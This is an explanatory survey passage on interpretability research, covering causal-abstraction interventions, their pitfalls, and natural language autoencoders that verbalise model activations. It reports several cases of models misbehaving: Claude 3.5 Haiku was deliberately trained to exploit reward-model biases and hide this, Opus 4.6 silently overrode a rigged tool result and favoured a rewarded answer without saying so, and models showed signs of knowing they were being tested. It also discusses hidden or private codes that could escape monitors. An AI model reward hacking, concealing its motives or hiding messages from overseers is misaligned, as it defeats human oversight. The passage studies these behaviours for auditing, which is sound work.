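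Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024 and used the three-number network to illustrate it. In that network, patching along the correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, has exactly the same effect as patching along the illusory one, $(1, 1, 0)$. Both directions give the same loss, so DAS would not favor the correct one.

Makelov and colleagues also studied a language model completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the illusory direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream passed Makelov and colleagues' further checks, and they consider subspaces of the stream less prone to the illusion.

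Wu and colleagues replied that the dormant-pathway interpretation is disputable, and that where such effects are real, they can reveal causal structure that exists in the network even if ordinary inputs don't use it. Much of the disagreement is about whether an interpretability study should describe what an intervention can make the network do or how the network computes its usual answers.

### Objectives that inflate the effect

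Swapping a learned subspace between inputs often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation, even though the whole activation contains the subspace. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the training objective can cause this larger effect, which researchers have often taken as a sign that the method isolated the variable better.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output halfway between them. To first order, swapping along one direction $d$ and swapping the whole activation have the effects

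$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad G = w \cdot \Delta.$$

Over any full set of perpendicular directions, the individual effects add up to $G$. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest together push the output back. For a single pair, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big).$$

In the two-number example, suppose the output is now the sum of both numbers, so that $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 0)$. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1, as does swapping along the property's direction, $(1, 0)$. Swapping along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ raises it by 1.21, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to that one lowers it by 0.21. The halfway direction scores higher because swapping along it also changes the second number, which is the same in both inputs,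 not because it represents the property more purely.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of the predicted answer, so it rewards directions with ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by training DAS from the same starting directions with different losses, on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. DAS trained with a squared error to match the effect of replacing the input missed that effect by a median of 3%.

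The geometry explains why the excess is so large. If all pairs share one direction of $w$ and the average change makes an angle $\theta$ with it, the best direction exceeds the whole by the factor

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big).$$

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. So most of the change in the activation is irrelevant to the answer, but a learned direction can use it to carry a larger signal.

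In six smaller models, swapping along the direction learned by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge a film review containing the word "cherished". Swapping the whole activation on this word at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, but swapping along the DAS direction had 86%. The DAS swap made the last word attend more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, nearly all of the extra effect disappeared.

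At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. A map of where DAS works can therefore include places that the network does not normally send the information through.

At least for these tasks, the result is not explained by a second property in the whole activation that pushes the output the other way. DAS would have good reason to leave out such a property. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this explanation with sentences in which both the subject noun and its number (singular or plural) had changed. When they changed only the number, the excess was about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

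An excess does not prove a direction wrong either, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful also had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream. On country and continent, swapping the whole activation is bound to fail because it transfers both facts, so DAS's lead there is not due only to inflated effects. But interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, so it may not show how much of the effect comes from the objective. The two later entries could score higher because they locate the variables better or because they inflate the effects more.

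### Mappings that can fit almost any causal model

Those two entries also raise a more basic problem. Arad and colleagues warn in the shared-task report that a non-linear mapping may find variables that the network doesn't have. They cite Sutter and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that causal abstraction is uninformative if the mapping between activations and variables can be any invertible function.

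Suppose a network has memorised the answer to every two-digit sum and never computes a carry. At some layer, each sum has its own activation. We could build an invertible mapping that rewrites each activation as a carry and a remainder, and assigns the correct carry to every real sum. The combination "$17 + 25$ with a carry of 0" belongs to no real sum, so we can choose which activation it maps back to. If we choose one right next to the activation for $17 + 15$, the network answers 32, as the carry model predicts. Repeating this for every sum would give perfect accuracy, even though the carry is computed by our mapping rather than by the network.

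A linear mapping is much more limited and can't fit every variable an experimenter proposes. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the carry scores stayed at chance even with DAS. But Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that their methods miss. A more flexible mapping might find such a variable, but its success alone would not show that the variable was already there.

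Linear mappings also need checking. Sutter and colleagues observed that they sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mapping has partly learned the task itself. CausalGym, an earlier benchmark paper cited by Tanyel and Ayvaz, reports that DAS produced effects even in a newly initialised model. Running the same search on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control.

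In the shared task, making DAS more flexible made little difference. The version with an MLP did no better overall than the simpler one with tanh, whose best layer scored 65% on the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods have found variables the models use.

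## Explaining activations in sentences

Someone has to name a variable before an interchange intervention can test it, and someone has to label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid both steps in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by turning an activation directly into a few sentences of English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses text as its intermediate code. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

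The Anthropic group trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It used them in the pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6, so it matters in practice whether the descriptions are true.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer is a copy of the network whose activations it explains. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally starts by turning each token into an embedding. Here the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.

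The reconstructor is another copy of the network, cut off after layer $l$, the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a second fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a learned constant vector then turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. With $a$ for the original activation, $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the text, training minimises

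$$L = \mathbb{E}_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid a)} \big[\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

All activations are first scaled to length 1, so only their direction counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_a \lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always answering with the average gives 0. Suppose that the only activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, equally common. Answering with the average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has a squared error of 0.5. A reconstructor that returns $(0.92, 0.38)$ for the first and $(0.38, 0.92)$ for the second has a squared error of 0.15, so its FVE is 0.7. Each reconstruction is then about 22 degrees away from the activation.

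The trained Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions preserve most of the variation between activations. The missing 20 to 40% could still matter to the network, as with the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders.

### Training on a reward for reconstruction

Two untrained copies cannot do this. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received a late-layer activation as a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and lists the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

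Claude writes the summaries from the text, not from the activation, by guessing what another model might be computing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A verbalizer could learn to write what such a summary would plausibly contain, even when the activation doesn't contain that information.

After the warm start, both models train on reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it samples. Its reward for a description is

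$$r(a, z) = -\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2 .$$

For openly available models, the procedure samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares them. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. A penalty on changes in the verbalizer's writing works against this. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start, $V_0$. The verbalizer then maximises

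$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(a, z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(V, V_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A strange word that slightly improves the reconstruction no longer pays if it was almost impossible after the warm start.

Readable text could contain a hidden code, for example in the order of the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. The writing got steadily worse during training, though.

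The method requires a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor also lets researchers intervene by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans this rhyme at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus 4.6 does the same.

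The researchers replaced every "rabbit" in the description with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model by the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad a \to a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Using the difference leaves the unexplained part of the activation unchanged. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, making the edit half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". Steering succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Other completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

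A more direct patch replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, but this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same patch consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA covered the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The weaker results for Opus may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

The edited text contained both words that the model then produced, so steering may have made those words more likely without replacing one plan with another. The researchers acknowledge this, and a second experiment avoids the problem.

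In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one. The researchers edited the descriptions of the activations at the end of the formula so that they described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, then averaged the steering vectors from five edited descriptions. Steering with this average produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

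The edit did not insert the answer, so it must have acted on something the model uses to choose between odd and even. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the opposite rule. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but it could represent an instruction or a tendency towards one kind of answer just as well as a belief. The effect is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

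Rescaling $\Delta$ limits what we can learn from either experiment about the reconstruction score. An edit that barely changes the reconstruction still becomes a strong intervention when $\Delta$ is scaled to half the length of the activation. Steering can therefore work with a claim that contributed almost nothing to the FVE.

### Checks against other evidence

During its audit, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned. One test used an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-execution tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's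 output.

This is useful confirmation because the graph comes from a separately trained model and does not depend on the verbalizer, but it covers only part of what the descriptions said. They also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, and not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore interpret the reference as the model registering the discrepancy, but the graph does not test that interpretation.

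In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions were useful even if some of their details were wrong, because the researchers could check the hypothesis against the training data.

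Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to check. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of it in the descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To test whether the measure tracks evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards and away from it and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction or did not change.

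Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The checks make it likely that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but they do not establish that this difference is a belief about being tested. The percentages are rough, because a transcript counted as showing awareness if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test.

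### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

The most demanding practical test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 biases of the reward models companies use to train chatbots. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give those recipes higher scores.

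An automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model to try to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

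The advantage depended on what else the auditor could use. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented paper, it often found the paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit to the motive behind it.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders needs some care because the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model. Both tools trained on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA's weights already contained knowledge of the paper. An activation might represent only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer might add the connection to reward models from knowledge in its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training brings out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor would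 get the right answer either way, but if the connection came from the verbalizer's weights, the explanation would describe something that the activation does not contain.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn repeatedly that the descriptions include false claims. In the couplet example, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a text on Korean history, a description named a historical source that the text did not mention.

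The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input from many descriptions and check whether the claims were true. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the input's subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before they trust a specific claim.

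The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Training for reconstruction might discourage false claims, because they should mislead the reconstructor. To test this, the researchers deleted one claim at a time. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

These checks all concern the input text, which anyone can read. There is no such reference for checking a claim that the model is planning something or trying to avoid detection. The verbalizer is a full language model and can add its own inferences. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

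### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the criterion itself is the problem, because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a description with two parts. The first names the apologetic words that the activation goes with, such as "unfortunately", and the second gives its purpose, which is to help the model break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new words did not change the reconstruction.

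The Dallas test, in which researchers replaced Texas features with California ones, would distinguish these descriptions, because a claim about what an activation does implies a prediction about what happens when someone changes it. Reconstruction involves no such prediction. Šekrst and Geld also cite as support the deletion experiment, in which false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness to the subject and not on truth.

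Their argument proves that a false explanation can score highly, but not that this happens often. If an activation stores a plan, a correct description of the plan could help to reconstruct the activation, and a wrong one could make the reconstruction worse. Experiments are needed to measure how much more true claims raise the score than false ones.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, he treated the verbalizer's description as the true account and scored it by how closely the activation reconstructed from it matched the original. He scored competing accounts the same way. The true account scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

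He also compared the true account with fluent rewrites in which another language model had changed one, two or four claims. He kept only the rewrites that a separate check confirmed had changed the meaning. One of them changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The true account won between 56% and 64% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. When the rewrite had one false claim, the true account won 60%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%.

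The angles between the vectors show why such a change has so little effect. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for angles of this size, the new error is roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

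The measured increases were:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05 degrees |
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A true description in different words therefore cost much more than a false one in nearly the same words.

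The experiment covers one NLA and a few dozen conversations, and it treats the verbalizer's descriptions as true. Since these often contain invented details, some rewrites may have replaced one false claim with another. In those cases the score should not systematically favor the original, which would pull the result towards chance. But the test was generous in comparing each account with the actual activation, which a human reader cannot do. It also used only claims that could be checked against the conversation, so it is unknown whether the score works better or worse for claims about the model's plans.

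*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released NLA for the same family of models. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Paraphrasing the descriptions worsened the reconstruction only slightly, while masking their content words ruined it. The reconstruction score seems to depend much more on a description's general subject than on any one fact in it.

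### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto also built small artificial settings in which he knew what each text contained. There the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relies on. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "red door" whenever a story was about Anna, the reconstructor could learn to recover Anna from those words, even though the story has no red door. Most of the codes in the experiments stopped working with a second reconstructor, which had never trained with the verbalizer and so hadn't learned them. Denamganaï's paraphrases turned up little sign of private codes in the Qwen NLA, so private codes can occur, but they are not a known defect of the large NLAs.

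Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model being explained. During training, simple linear predictors read one of its layers and try to recover chosen facts about the text, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. The model learns to predict text and to keep these facts readable at the same time:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\, L_{\text{predictors}} .$$

In the artificial settings, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia 160M, a small real language model. The share of stated words that had really occurred rose from 0.06 to between 0.44 and 0.46, so more than half of the statements were still false. The harm to the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but was clear with 512.

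RECAP made the verbalizer's descriptions easier to check more than it improved the descriptions themselves. Dingeto fitted a separate linear probe to the activations and used it to score the verbalizer's claims. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary added false words to the descriptions but kept the reconstruction score high, the probe still succeeded 95% of the time, whereas the probe for the model without RECAP fell to chance.

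The protection applies only to facts that someone chose in advance, and it has to be part of the model's training. It also verifies only what an activation stores. Patching the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so a claim could pass the probe even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its output.

### More layers, fewer false claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the NLA without changing the target model, using Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned summary of activations at earlier tokens, but the reconstructor still has to recover only layer 24. The additional layers made the verbalizer better at reporting a concept the researchers had inserted at layer 12, and at revealing some secret words the model had learned to conceal. The summary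 of earlier tokens helped it identify the historical period of a text.

To reduce false claims, they added a second reward for the last 50 training steps. Another language model checked each description against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially and little else got worse, though the verbalizer lost some sensitivity to inserted concepts. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For instance, a description that had named particular universities changed to mention an "academic event or presentation announcement". *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also tries to reduce invented detail, using preference training.

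Every score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 500 the descriptions had become worse at giving a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem and at showing when a text was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because a description has limited space, details that help the reconstructor may displace details that help an auditor. If so, the FVE is a poor measure for deciding when to stop training.

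One of their tests measures whether an NLA's description reveals what caused a model's error. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether it had. Neither the new design nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the judge's score. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar finding by Karvonen and colleagues, that NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.
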